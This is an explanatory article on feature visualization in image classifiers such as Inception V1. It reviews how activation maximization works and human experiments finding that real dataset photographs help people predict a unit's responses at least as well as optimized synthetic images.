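# Do feature visualizations help people understand neural networks? The evidence that dataset examples help more

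## What are feature visualizations, and why were they expected to explain more than dataset examples?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimized to activate one chosen part of a neural network as strongly as possible. Researchers use these images to work out what that part responds to. If the image is full of fur, for example, the part presumably has something to do with fur. The simpler alternative is a dataset example, a real photograph that strongly activates the same part. Many of the researchers who developed feature visualization expected the synthetic images to explain more than the photographs, but controlled experiments with people since 2020 have found that the photographs help people understand the network at least as much.

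### Units, channels and activations

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, the kind of image classifier that came to dominate computer vision in the 2010s. The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), and passes it through a stack of layers. Its basic unit is a model neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero (Kriegeskorte, 2015, *Deep Neural Networks*). The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights.

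Each neuron in a convolutional layer gets its input from a small patch of the layer below. The network reuses the same weights at every position in the image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting in others. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, which outputs a small map of numbers that are high where the pattern occurs. For example, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each with 13 × 13 positions. Channel 151 responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, even though ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train the network, has no category for faces.

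To speak of *the* activation of a channel one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the average over all positions. If $h_{u,v}(x)$ is the output at position $(u,v)$ for an image $x$, and the map has $H \times W$ positions, then

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} h_{u,v}(x).$$

For channel 151, that is an average of 169 numbers. Researchers call whatever they want to explain a "unit". A unit can be a single neuron, but networks often contain millions of neurons, so it usually means a channel. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* still counts over 5,000 channels in Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network used in most of the later experiments.

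### Two ways to show what a unit responds to

In the 1950s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular angle. The same approach is easy to apply to an artificial network. Researchers run every image in a dataset through the network, record a unit's activation for each, and display the images that activate it most, commonly nine.

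Activation maximization doesn't use the dataset. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image, which is the reverse of training.

1. Start from an image $x_0$ of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation $a(x_0)$.
3. Compute the gradient $\partial a / \partial x$, which gives, for every colour value of every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
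4. Move all the values a small step in the direction of the gradient.
5. Repeat, often a thousand times or more, until the activation reaches a set threshold or stops climbing.

Each pass through the loop is the update $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \partial a(x_t)/\partial x_t$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size. In practice nearly everyone adds a second term, so that the image they are after is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big].$$

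$R(x)$ is a regularizer, a penalty that is large for images that look like static and small for images that look more like photographs, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A typical $R$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels (the "total variation"), so smooth images get a smaller penalty than speckled ones.

Feature visualization goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). They were dissatisfied with dataset examples because it was unclear how many to keep for each unit, how to combine them, and, if only part of each image mattered, how to tell which part by looking. Their networks were small and not convolutional, and their images were 28 × 28 handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural scenes. They kept the image's norm (its overall size) fixed by rescaling it after every step, instead of using a penalty.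 To their surprise, most of the nine random starts they tried for a unit led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 patches, the optimization no longer settled on one answer. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple, though they had some hope for convolutional networks.

Erhan and colleagues also compared the optimized images with samples that one of their networks generated, and these samples looked like training data. The optimized images looked more like parts, and the reader had to imagine which whole examples would fit them. The samples were whole examples, and the reader had to find what they shared. Dataset examples give the reader the same task as the samples, and much of the later dispute is about which of the two tasks people do better.

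### Why the plain method produces noise

On photograph-sized images, the loop without a regularizer produces a picture that people can't interpret. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, shows an example for a network's "bell pepper" output. The image strongly activates the unit and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static.

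The noise arises partly because the optimizer can change so many values, about 155,000 in a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels. The gradient shifts them all slightly at once, and because networks behave almost linearly over small changes, the contributions add up to a large activation without forming a shape. Adversarial examples, which are photographs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label, rely on the same effect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suspected that layers that skip positions to shrink the map also contribute, because they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They added that nobody fully understood where the noise came from.

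Much of the research between 2009 and 2017 therefore went into regularizers. Some groups blurred the image a little at every step or penalized extreme pixel values. These methods helped, but blurring also suppresses real edges. Others had the optimizer control a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, which limited the search to images that network could generate. This gave the most photographic results, but it is hard to tell which parts of such a picture come from the unit and which from the second network. Researchers still propose new methods, such as *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025).

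Olah and colleagues placed these options on a scale by how tightly they constrain the image. With no constraint, optimization produces static. Dataset examples are at the opposite end, where the constraint is so tight that only existing photographs qualify. Moving towards that end makes the images more realistic but, they warned, brings back misleading correlations.

### What the 2017 method added

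Most later experiments tested the version of feature visualization from this 2017 article in the online journal *Distill*. The article visualizes features of Inception V1, mostly by optimizing whole channels, and combines three techniques.

The first was to adjust the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine grain, and its Fourier coefficients record how strong each pattern is. Olah and colleagues rescaled the coefficients so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and they also removed the correlations between colours that they had measured in the training photographs. This change of coordinates does not affect which image gives the highest activation, but it changes the direction in which the activation climbs fastest, and the new direction contains much less fine grain. They were not certain whether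 this only speeds up the climb or also steers it towards different images.

They also disturbed the image at random before every step, shifting it by up to 16 pixels, scaling it by up to 5 per cent, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8. Static that excites a unit only when every pixel sits in exactly the right place does not survive this treatment. A curve or a patch of fur does. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, write the combined loop in one line:

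$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta\, \nabla_{z}\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_i))\big),$$

where $z$ holds the Fourier coefficients, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them back into an image, $\tau$ is the random disturbance and $\eta$ is the step size. The 2017 team ran 2,560 such steps per image.

The remaining device was a diversity term, meant to deal with the fact that optimization tends to give one extreme picture per unit while a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. They optimized a batch of images at once and rewarded the batch for being varied. For each image $m$ they computed a matrix $G_m$ that records which channels of the layer are active in the same places, a common measure of an image's texture or style, and added

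$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n \neq m} \cos\big(G_m, G_n\big),$$

with the matrices flattened into vectors, so that the score rises as the styles of the images move apart.

In one of their examples, plain optimization for a channel produced the top of a dog's head with both eyes, and a reader would naturally have called the channel a dog-head detector. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, but they all showed fur. The team then checked the dataset examples, which broadly fit the fur interpretation and included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

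Expectations for feature visualizations were high. Google Research announced in *Feature Visualization* (2017), which accompanied the article, that its researchers could now visualize what every neuron in the network detects, from edges through textures and patterns to parts of objects.

### The argument for synthetic images

Searching a dataset is easy, but Olah and colleagues argued for optimization mainly because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They compared dataset examples with optimized images for four channels. For one channel, the photographs suggested baseballs and the optimized image suggested stripes. For the others, the question was whether the channel responded to animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or the sky behind them.

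Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, give the example of a unit that responds to dog eyes. In photographs, dog eyes nearly always come with the rest of a dog's face, so the top nine images will all be dog faces, and a person looking at them cannot tell whether the eyes or the whole face activated the unit. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about a bird on a branch, where the unit might be responding to either. Optimization starts from noise and changes a pixel only if the change raises the activation. If eyes are enough to activate the unit, the resulting image should show eyes without the rest of the face.

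This argument is good but limited. Optimization tests the network on images outside the dataset, and sorting photographs cannot separate two things that always appear together in them. *Curve Detectors*, a later *Distill* article on units that respond to curved lines, used this argument when it claimed that its visualizations, together with attribution experiments, establish a causal link, since running the detector "in reverse" produces a curve. Zhu and Cangelosi repeated the 2017 claim almost word for word in 2025.

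But the argument only works if everything in the final image is there because of the unit, and the method does not guarantee this. The regularizer and the diversity term also shape the image. Olah and colleagues reported that the pressure to make images differ can cause unrelated things to appear, such as eyes, which could mislead a reader trying to decide whether a unit responds to eyes or faces. The optimizer may also include anything that raises activation even slightly, and the image does not show, for example, that the snout contributed most and the fur hardly anything.

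Another limitation is that knowing where a function peaks does not tell you how it behaves elsewhere, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out. The 2017 article largely acknowledged this. It said that dataset examples have a "big advantage" in diversity, because you can look at photographs that activate a unit strongly, moderately or not at all, and that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

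### Doubts before any experiment

Kriegeskorte raised an early worry about selection in 2015, warning that the units in published pictures had been picked with a bias towards interpretable ones, and that such units "may be the exception rather than the rule". He was writing about a related technique, which takes a real photograph and traces back which parts of it drove a unit, but the worry easily extends to optimized images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to them. The 2017 team had partly addressed the worry by publishing a visualization of every channel in the network. Sceptics can therefore look at the ones that are hard to interpret, but this doesn't establish how many of the visualizations a person can use.

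Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued more broadly that the field relied on intuitions nobody had checked. They blamed the "seductive allure of visualization", in which a striking picture gives a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They illustrated how an optimized image can mislead with a thought experiment they credited to Huszár. In it, a unit responds to random noise, such as television static. If its activation measures how probable an image is as a sample of that noise, a plain grey square scores highest, because grey is the most likely value for each pixel. Activation maximization would return the grey square, and nobody looking at it would think of static. A regularizer that favours smooth images would push the result even more strongly towards grey. Dataset examples would show what the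 unit responds to, provided the dataset contained some static.

The case is hypothetical, and most of what Leavitt and Morcos say applies to dataset examples too, since both kinds of image can lead readers to treat a few extreme cases as a full account of a unit. Their stronger evidence concerned attribution maps, which are heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to a network's output. These maps had been popular for years because they looked sensible. Researchers then scrambled the networks' weights and found that many of the methods still produced nearly the same maps. In two studies that asked people to predict a network's answers, the maps helped weakly or not at all. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard that an interpretability claim must be falsifiable in principle.

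If feature visualizations tell people what a unit responds to, then someone who has studied them should be able to predict the unit's response to an image they have not seen. Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing people images meant to explain a unit, then asking which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. A person who has learned nothing will be right half the time. They ran the same test with dataset examples in place of the synthetic images and compared the scores.

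## Which helps people more to predict what a unit responds to?

Borowski and colleagues included photographs in their experiment as a simple baseline that a more elaborate method should beat. To their surprise, people predicted a unit's response better with the photographs, choosing correctly on 92 per cent of trials, against 82 per cent with feature visualizations. Both scores are far above chance, so the feature visualizations did help. The size of the gap depends on the details of the test.

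### One trial, step by step

The participant sees a screen with nine reference images on the right, nine on the left and two query images in the middle. All eighteen reference images are for the same unit. Those on the right activate it very strongly, and those on the left push its activation as low as possible. The lowest activations are usually below zero because the team measured them before the nonlinear step that removes negative values. Both query images are real photographs. One activates the unit strongly, and the other is among the photographs with the lowest activations. The participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly.

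Below each query image are the numbers 1 (not confident), 2 (somewhat confident) and 3 (very confident). Participants click one of these six numbers to give both their choice and their confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long each answer takes. After each answer, a green frame appears around the correct photograph so that participants can learn from their mistakes.

Participants did not know which layer the unit came from. For people without a background in neural networks, the team called the images on the right the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which query image would also be a favourite. Their project page describes the task as deciding which image in the middle is more similar to those on the right.

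Participants saw feature visualizations as reference images in the first condition, dataset examples in the second, and no reference images in the third. The two query images were photographs in all three conditions.

### The network and the images

The network was Inception V1, with the weights and code that accompanied the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. The team generated nine synthetic images per unit with that article's settings, including its diversity term. They minimized the unit's activation instead of maximizing it to make the images for the left side of the screen. They did not tune the settings for each layer, and they noted that tuning might have changed the scores.

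To choose the photographs, they ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through the network and ranked them by each unit's activation. They took the reference and query photographs from the two ends of this ranking. Different participants saw different photographs for the same unit, so that the results wouldn't depend on a few particular pictures. Because of a small programming error, which they found and reported afterwards, they drew on 110 photographs at each end instead of 200. The strongly activating query photograph always ranked between 91st and 110th, and the other query photograph was always among the twenty lowest.

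The synthetic images were less useful than the photographs for predicting a unit's responses, even though they almost always activated the unit about ten times as strongly. The team tried to remove this difference in activation by stopping the optimization once the synthetic images activated the unit as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so the experiments used the full-strength versions.

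### Who took part, and which units they saw

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in Experiment I and saw 45 units from Inception V1. The team drew 36 of the units at random, one from each of the four parallel branches in each of the network's nine modules. It picked the other nine by hand because their visualizations were easy to interpret.

Every participant worked through all 45 units in all three conditions. Half saw the synthetic images before the photographs, and the other half saw the photographs first. Trials without reference images came at the beginning and end. To check that people were paying attention, the experiment included some "catch" trials in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of these 180 trials.

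Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 randomly chosen units from every second module. It compared experts with lay people and varied the number of reference images, but had no condition without references.

### The main result

In Experiment I, participants chose correctly on 82 ± 4 per cent of trials with synthetic references and on 92 ± 2 per cent with photographs. The ± figures are two standard errors of the mean across participants, which gives a rough range where the true average is likely to lie, and the two ranges do not overlap. Without reference images, participants were close to chance, so their success came from the references and not from cues in the query photographs, such as a tendency for strongly activating photographs to look more striking.

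The difference looks larger when expressed as mistakes. Participants made about 18 errors per 100 trials with synthetic images and about 8 with photographs, so photographs more than halved the errors. If we assume that people either recognize the answer or toss a coin, a score of $p$ means that they recognized the answer in a share $2p - 1$ of the trials, which is 64 per cent with synthetic images and 84 per cent with photographs. These shares are only a rough guide, because real participants also have hunches that are better than a coin toss.

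When participants answered correctly, they gave the highest confidence rating much more often with photographs than with feature visualizations, and they answered about 3.7 seconds sooner on average. Their better results with photographs therefore did not come from taking longer.

### Experts, hand-picked units and layers

In Experiment II, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experts and lay people (p = 0.44), though they had expected experts to do better. Both groups did better with photographs than with feature visualizations, and the size of that advantage did not differ significantly between the groups.

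They also split the experts by how well they knew the method, from people who had never come across feature visualizations to people who had made such images themselves. As experience increased, accuracy with synthetic images fell in Experiment I and rose in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so neither trend is reliable. Computational neuroscientists, some of whom know similar images from work on the brains of monkeys and rodents, did about as well as machine learning researchers.

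The hand-picked units help address Kriegeskorte's worry that the units in published pictures are unusually easy to interpret. Seven of the nine came from the selection in *Feature Visualization*, and the team chose the other two for layers that this selection did not cover. Accuracy was slightly higher on the hand-picked units than on the random ones, but the difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or for synthetic images (p = 0.18). It was significant when the team pooled both kinds of reference (p = 0.035), and they concluded that selection matters a little at most. With nine hand-picked units and ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, photographs also led to higher accuracy on the units whose synthetic images looked clearest, so their advantage did not come from testing feature visualizations only on obscure units.

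Photographs helped more than synthetic images in most layers and in all four branches. Participants could match both the simple patterns of early layers and the objects of late ones, and only the first and last of the nine modules seemed slightly harder, with either kind of reference. The team had expected synthetic images to do better in early layers, where the patterns are simple, but they didn't. The team suspected that the diversity term and the untuned settings had made some of those images worse.

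### How many images, and of which kind

Several participants in Experiment I mentioned a shortcut. If one query image clearly belonged with the weakly activating images on the left, the other had to be the answer, even if they couldn't tell what the images on the right had in common. Publications usually show only strongly activating images, so part of the 82 per cent might have come from information their readers don't get. Experiment II therefore compared four layouts: one strongly activating image, one image of each extreme, nine strongly activating images, and nine of each extreme.

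With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 ± 4 per cent for a photograph and 65 ± 5 per cent for a synthetic image. Adding more images, or adding weakly activating ones, improved both scores, and accuracy was higher with photographs in all four layouts. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, the layout of Experiment I, accuracy rose by 18 points to 91 ± 3 per cent for photographs, but by only about 7 points to 72 ± 4 per cent for synthetic images.

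This fits the contrast Erhan and colleagues had drawn between finding what whole examples share and imagining which examples would fit an optimized image. One photograph of a dog on grass could mean that the unit responds to dogs, grass, fur or the colour green, and nine photographs with different backgrounds rule out some of these. Eight more optimized images of the same strange kind may not make it much easier to imagine which examples would fit.

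Participants' accuracy with photographs was almost the same in the two experiments, at 92 and 91 per cent, but their accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82 to 72 per cent, so the gap grew from 10 points to 19. The second experiment used a different set of units, without the hand-picked ones, and most of its participants were lay people, but neither factor had made a significant difference when the team tested it directly, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

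### The same test online

Zimmermann and colleagues, a team with most of the same members, repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They needed to know whether online participants would give usable data for a new experiment, so they checked whether these participants would reproduce the known advantage of photographs. They recruited 260 people, 130 for each kind of reference image. Each person answered one main trial for each of the network's nine modules, all with units from the same branch.

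The team expected noisier answers than in the lab, so they chose a sample large enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. Before collecting data, they also set rules for excluding careless participants. To be included, people had to get at least two of three catch trials right, spend at least 15 seconds on the instructions, take between 90 seconds and ten minutes to finish, and not choose the same side every time.

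Accuracy online was 84 ± 3 per cent with photographs and 65 ± 3 per cent with synthetic images. The table compares these figures with the lab results.

| Test | Participants | Reference images per trial | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 10 | nine high, nine low | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II | 23 | nine high, nine low | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment II | 23 | one high | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
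| Online replication | 260 | nine high, nine low | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

The best-known comparison, 82 per cent accuracy with feature visualizations against 92 with photographs, is the most favourable to feature visualizations of the three that used the full set of references. In the other two, the gap is about 19 points. Accuracy also varies more between tests with feature visualizations (65 to 82 per cent) than with photographs (84 to 92). The replication came from the same research group and used the same network, so it makes a chance result from a small sample of people less likely, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the task itself.

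### Units on which people succeeded or failed

Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For some units in Experiment I, all ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of reference. These units tended to respond to clear parts of objects or to simple shapes. For one of them, one side of the screen showed dogs and the other showed humans. For another, one side showed round things and the other showed angular things.

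For one unit in a middle layer, only four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another unit, in the last module, four chose correctly with photographs and nine with synthetic images. In both cases, the less helpful reference images were very varied, and participants apparently could not find a common theme. Ten answers per unit are too few to be sure about any single unit, but the second case shows that the photographs' advantage is an average and that synthetic images can help more for individual units.

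The researchers could not always predict how well participants would do from how clear the images looked. One unit in the first module separates horizontal from vertical stripes. The photographs showed this plainly and the synthetic images did not, yet eight people answered correctly with the photographs and seven with the synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues said they were often surprised by participants' correct answers and could not explain how participants had found them. People may match colour or texture without being able to name what they are matching. If so, they can answer correctly without having in mind a statement such as "this unit responds to vertical stripes".

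### What the participants thought of the images

The team also asked participants to rate, on a slider from −100 to +100, how intuitively a unit's feature visualizations explained photographs that strongly activated it. Participants did this before the main trials, and again afterwards in Experiment II. They rated three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer, all chosen because they were easy to interpret.

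The ratings varied widely between people and were neutral on average. Doing the experiment raised them significantly for only one of the three units. So on average, people did not find the images much of an explanation, even though images of the same kind raised accuracy from near chance to 82 per cent.

In interviews afterwards, participants said that some synthetic images made sense immediately, while others matched no concept they could think of. A few found the synthetic images exhausting. Four reported that their first "gut feeling" was more reliable than careful thought, and three stressed how much the weakly activating images had helped them. Participants looked for different things, including colours, edges, the orientation of lines, repeated patterns and small objects, and most changed their approach during the experiment. Lay participants in particular said that the feedback after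 each trial had taught them new strategies.

Because participants received feedback, some of their score may reflect practice. At the end of Experiment I, each participant saw six earlier trials again for each condition, the three they had been most confident about and the three they had been least confident about. Scores on these trials rose most without reference images, rose a little with photographs and fell slightly with synthetic images. Many participants remembered the trials, which probably explains the gain without references, where they had nothing else to go on.

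### What the result leaves open

Borowski and colleagues designed the experiment to get the best possible performance. They used the most extreme photographs as query images, gave participants unlimited time, and showed eighteen references in the main layout. They therefore described their scores as an upper bound on how helpful the images are, and warned that people might do worse when the two query images differ less in how strongly they activate a unit. They also tested only one feature visualization method, one network, and one way of measuring whether an explanation works. Their suggested next steps included using query images with more similar activations and showing synthetic and real images side by side.

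They anticipated the objection that photographs may help people more only because they look more like the query photographs, and replied that feature visualizations are meant to explain how a network responds to real images. Since regularizers already make synthetic images look more natural, they also asked whether natural images might be all that people need.

In *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this study, Borowski (2022) concluded more cautiously that people can understand something of a network's inner workings from feature visualizations, but that other images, such as dataset examples, are also useful and sometimes more so. They weren't more useful in the dissertation's second task, in which people predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph and did about equally well with either kind of image.

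The original task can't show whether people know what causes a unit to respond. Someone who studies nine photographs of dogs and wrongly concludes that the dog-eye unit responds to whole dog faces will still get the trial right by choosing a photograph of a dog over one of a car. Optimized images were supposed to be better than photographs at helping people tell the eyes from the face, but choosing between two photographs from opposite ends of the ranking seldom requires that distinction.

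## Do feature visualizations show people what causes a response?

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their second task to test the claim that feature visualizations show what causes a unit to respond. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. They were right on 67 per cent of trials after studying feature visualizations, the same as after studying photographs, and on 60 per cent with nothing to study.

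### From causes to predictions

The task is based on the idea that someone who understands a cause can predict what happens when it changes. Suppose a person has learned from feature visualizations that a unit responds to dog eyes. They should expect covering the eyes to lower its activation and covering the ears to leave it about the same. Someone who has seen only photographs of dogs, and thinks the unit responds to whole faces, has no reason to expect this difference.

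Comments from reviewers and other readers of the study by Borowski and colleagues prompted this new experiment. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues thank Chris Olah, the first author of *Feature Visualization*, among these readers. Borowski later said that the first task measures how informative the images are in general and the second measures how well they support causal understanding, and concluded that an experiment has to match the claim it is supposed to test.

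The design simplifies a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. In their version, people see a model's input, its output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the output to be different. Open answers are hard to collect and score by the thousand, so Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to choose between two possible changes.

### Where the patches go

The left of the screen shows up to nine reference images. The right shows a photograph that activates the unit very strongly, with the two copies below it. Each copy has a square of 90 × 90 pixels, covering 16 per cent of the image, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The instructions explain, without mentioning activations, that a machine "favors" certain images, and ask which of the two copies it would favour more. Participants answer on the same three-step confidence scale as in the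 earlier experiments.

The team did not place the squares by eye. For each photograph $x$, they computed the unit's activation with the square at every possible position $p$, and kept the two extremes:

$$p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p\, a(x_p), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p\, a(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is the copy with the square at position $p$. The square at $p_{\text{low}}$ hides the region that matters most to the unit, and the copy with the square at $p_{\text{high}}$ is the correct answer. This procedure makes the difference between the copies as large as a square of this size allows. It also means that the two squares sometimes overlap.

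The team ranked about 600,000 ImageNet training images by each unit's activation to find the photographs. They used the 20 strongest as test photographs and the next strongest as references, though the results come from only half of these sets. Unlike the main layout of the earlier experiments, this one had no weakly activating references, so participants couldn't find the answer by ruling out whatever resembled such references.

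A photograph with a blank square in it might be so unusual that the network's response to it means little. To check this, the team compared the network's five most likely labels for each image before and after covering part of it. The labels agreed for 97.8 per cent of the images. The team also checked that the reference photographs rarely had the same ImageNet label as the test photograph, because otherwise the task might have measured how well people sort pictures into ImageNet's categories.

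### Five kinds of reference

One group of participants saw nine feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method and its diversity term. A second group saw nine photographs. A third saw five photographs and four feature visualizations, which is how researchers often look at a unit. The team thought this mixture might work better than either kind alone, since the synthetic images were supposed to be precise and the photographs easy to understand.

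For a fourth group, the team blurred each reference photograph except for one square, the same size as the square in the test photographs. They placed the sharp square where it left the activation highest, so it shows the part of the photograph that matters most to the unit. These references are nearly the reverse of the test photographs, where a square hides that part. The fifth group saw no reference images.

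Each group had 50 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 18 units came from Experiment I of the earlier study, one from each of two branches in each of Inception V1's nine modules. Before the main trials, participants practised on blocks of four easy trials, with feedback, until they got a whole block right. The group without references didn't have to, because those trials have no obvious answer without them. Everyone then answered 18 main trials, one per unit, mixed with three catch trials, without feedback. There were ten sets of test photographs, and five people in each group saw each set.

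The team fixed five checks in advance and replaced anyone who failed one:

- pass the practice within five attempts;
- answer at least two of the three catch trials correctly;
- choose each side at least once;
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions;
- finish the whole experiment in between 90 seconds and 15 minutes.

The minimum times were shorter for the group without references.

The two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, also took part as experts. They answered all ten sets in all five conditions to estimate how well anybody could do. They were not typical participants, since they had designed the task and saw the same test photographs repeatedly.

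### A four-way tie

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

The ± figures for accuracy are again two standard errors. The abstract of the final paper gives 68 per cent for synthetic images, and the main text gives 67. All four kinds of reference helped significantly compared with none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. If we again assume that people either recognize the answer or guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right, crowdworkers recognized it in about 34 per cent of trials with feature visualizations and in 20 per cent with no references.

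Zimmermann and colleagues gave several reasons to think that this tie did not come from careless participants, who would ignore the references and so score the same whichever ones they got. Crowdworkers took longer when they had references, some wrote that they found the task interesting, and their answers agreed with one another more than chance would produce. The experts, who certainly tried, scored only 1 to 6 points higher. They did best with photographs, scoring 4 points higher than with synthetic images, but two people are too few to conclude much from that difference.

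### How far common sense goes

Participants without references scored close to chance in Experiment I but 60 per cent in this one, because the test photograph itself contains clues. If a photograph of a bird against an empty sky activates a unit very strongly, covering the bird will probably lower the activation more than covering the sky, whatever the unit is.

The team measured how far such reasoning goes by scoring four simple rules that use no references.

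| Rule: choose the copy in which the square … | Correct |
|---|---|
| lies further from the centre of the picture | 49% |
| hides less of the main object | 63% |
| hides the more uniform area, such as plain sky | 63% |
| hides the area that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

To score the last rule, the team used DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. For the main-object rule, three team members labelled every photograph by hand. They were very unsure about 58 of the 180 trials, often because the photograph had no clear main object, and the team replaced those answers with coin tosses. The 63 per cent is the average of the three people's scores. With a majority vote instead, the main-object rule reached 70 ± 2 per cent, which is higher than the average crowdworker's score with any kind of reference.

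In the main analysis, the best simple rules score within 4 points of people who have studied nine feature visualizations. Participants could have achieved most of their improvement over chance by looking for the main object. The references did help, since people given the same photographs without them did 7 points worse, but that is a small gain for a method that was supposed to show what causes a unit to respond.

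### Same score, different choices

Two groups can have the same accuracy and still answer quite differently. The team therefore compared individual answers, trial by trial, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two participants agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance.

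Participants who had seen photographs agreed with one another most, with an average kappa of 0.33. The average was 0.29 in the mixed group, 0.28 in the group without references, 0.24 in the blurred group and 0.14 in the synthetic group. People who had studied the same feature visualizations agreed with one another less than people who had seen no reference images. The team suspected that people take more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar.

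All groups agreed somewhat with the rule based on where people look. Agreement was strongest in the photograph group (0.40) and weakest in the synthetic group (0.27), although the margins of error overlap. Photographs may have helped partly by confirming that the eye-catching object was the one to protect, while feature visualizations led different people to different guesses. The data don't settle this, but they count against the idea that a feature visualization gives everyone the same precise hint.

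### Easy and hard units

Accuracy depended much more on the unit than on the kind of reference. People did very well on one unit in the eighth module that seems to respond to yellow and black together, a pattern easy to see in both the references and the test photographs. For most units, they were at or a little above chance. They were clearly below chance for one unit in the second module, so something in the pictures seems to have led them to choose the wrong copy. Neither the references nor the test photographs for that unit have an obvious theme. In the workshop version of the paper, Zimmermann and colleagues also noted a few units for which accuracy was about 20 points higher with references than without them.

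Results also differed between test photographs for the same unit, partly because only five people in each group saw each photograph. Another reason is that the choice of square matters more in some photographs than in others. The team measured this with the relative activation difference,

$$d = \frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)}.$$

For example, if a photograph gives an activation of 10, and the two copies give 9 and 4, then $d$ is 0.5. Although the team had chosen the most strongly activating photographs for each unit, $d$ varied widely. As they had expected, accuracy tended to rise with $d$. The trend was clear for units in the pooling branch, where the rank correlations between $d$ and accuracy were about 0.4 to 0.6, but much weaker in the other branch they tested. In the pooling branch, the trend also appeared in the group without references, so some trials with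 large differences were easy from the test photograph alone.

### Why a tie counts against the causal claim

*Feature Visualization* argued that optimized images isolate the causes of a response better than dataset examples do. If people benefit from that advantage, they should predict the effect of covering part of a photograph better with optimized images than with dataset examples. They didn't, even though the researchers had chosen the task to suit this claimed strength.

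People in the mixed condition, who saw both photographs and synthetic images, also scored 67 per cent. If photographs show the general theme and synthetic images show which part of it matters, people who see both should do better than people who see only one.

The experiment cannot show whether feature visualizations fail to isolate the cause of a response or isolate it in a form that untrained people cannot read, because it measures the images and their readers together. But the experts, who had worked with such images for years or at least through several studies, gained no more from them than from photographs. Even if the images do isolate the cause, they have not explained the unit to people who cannot read them.

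The tie is still weaker evidence than it looks. The standard errors of the two main scores are about 2 and 1.5 points, so the difference between them is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The experiment could have missed a true advantage of 3 or 4 points for synthetic images, which would be a large part of the 7 points that references added in total, though it does rule out a big advantage.

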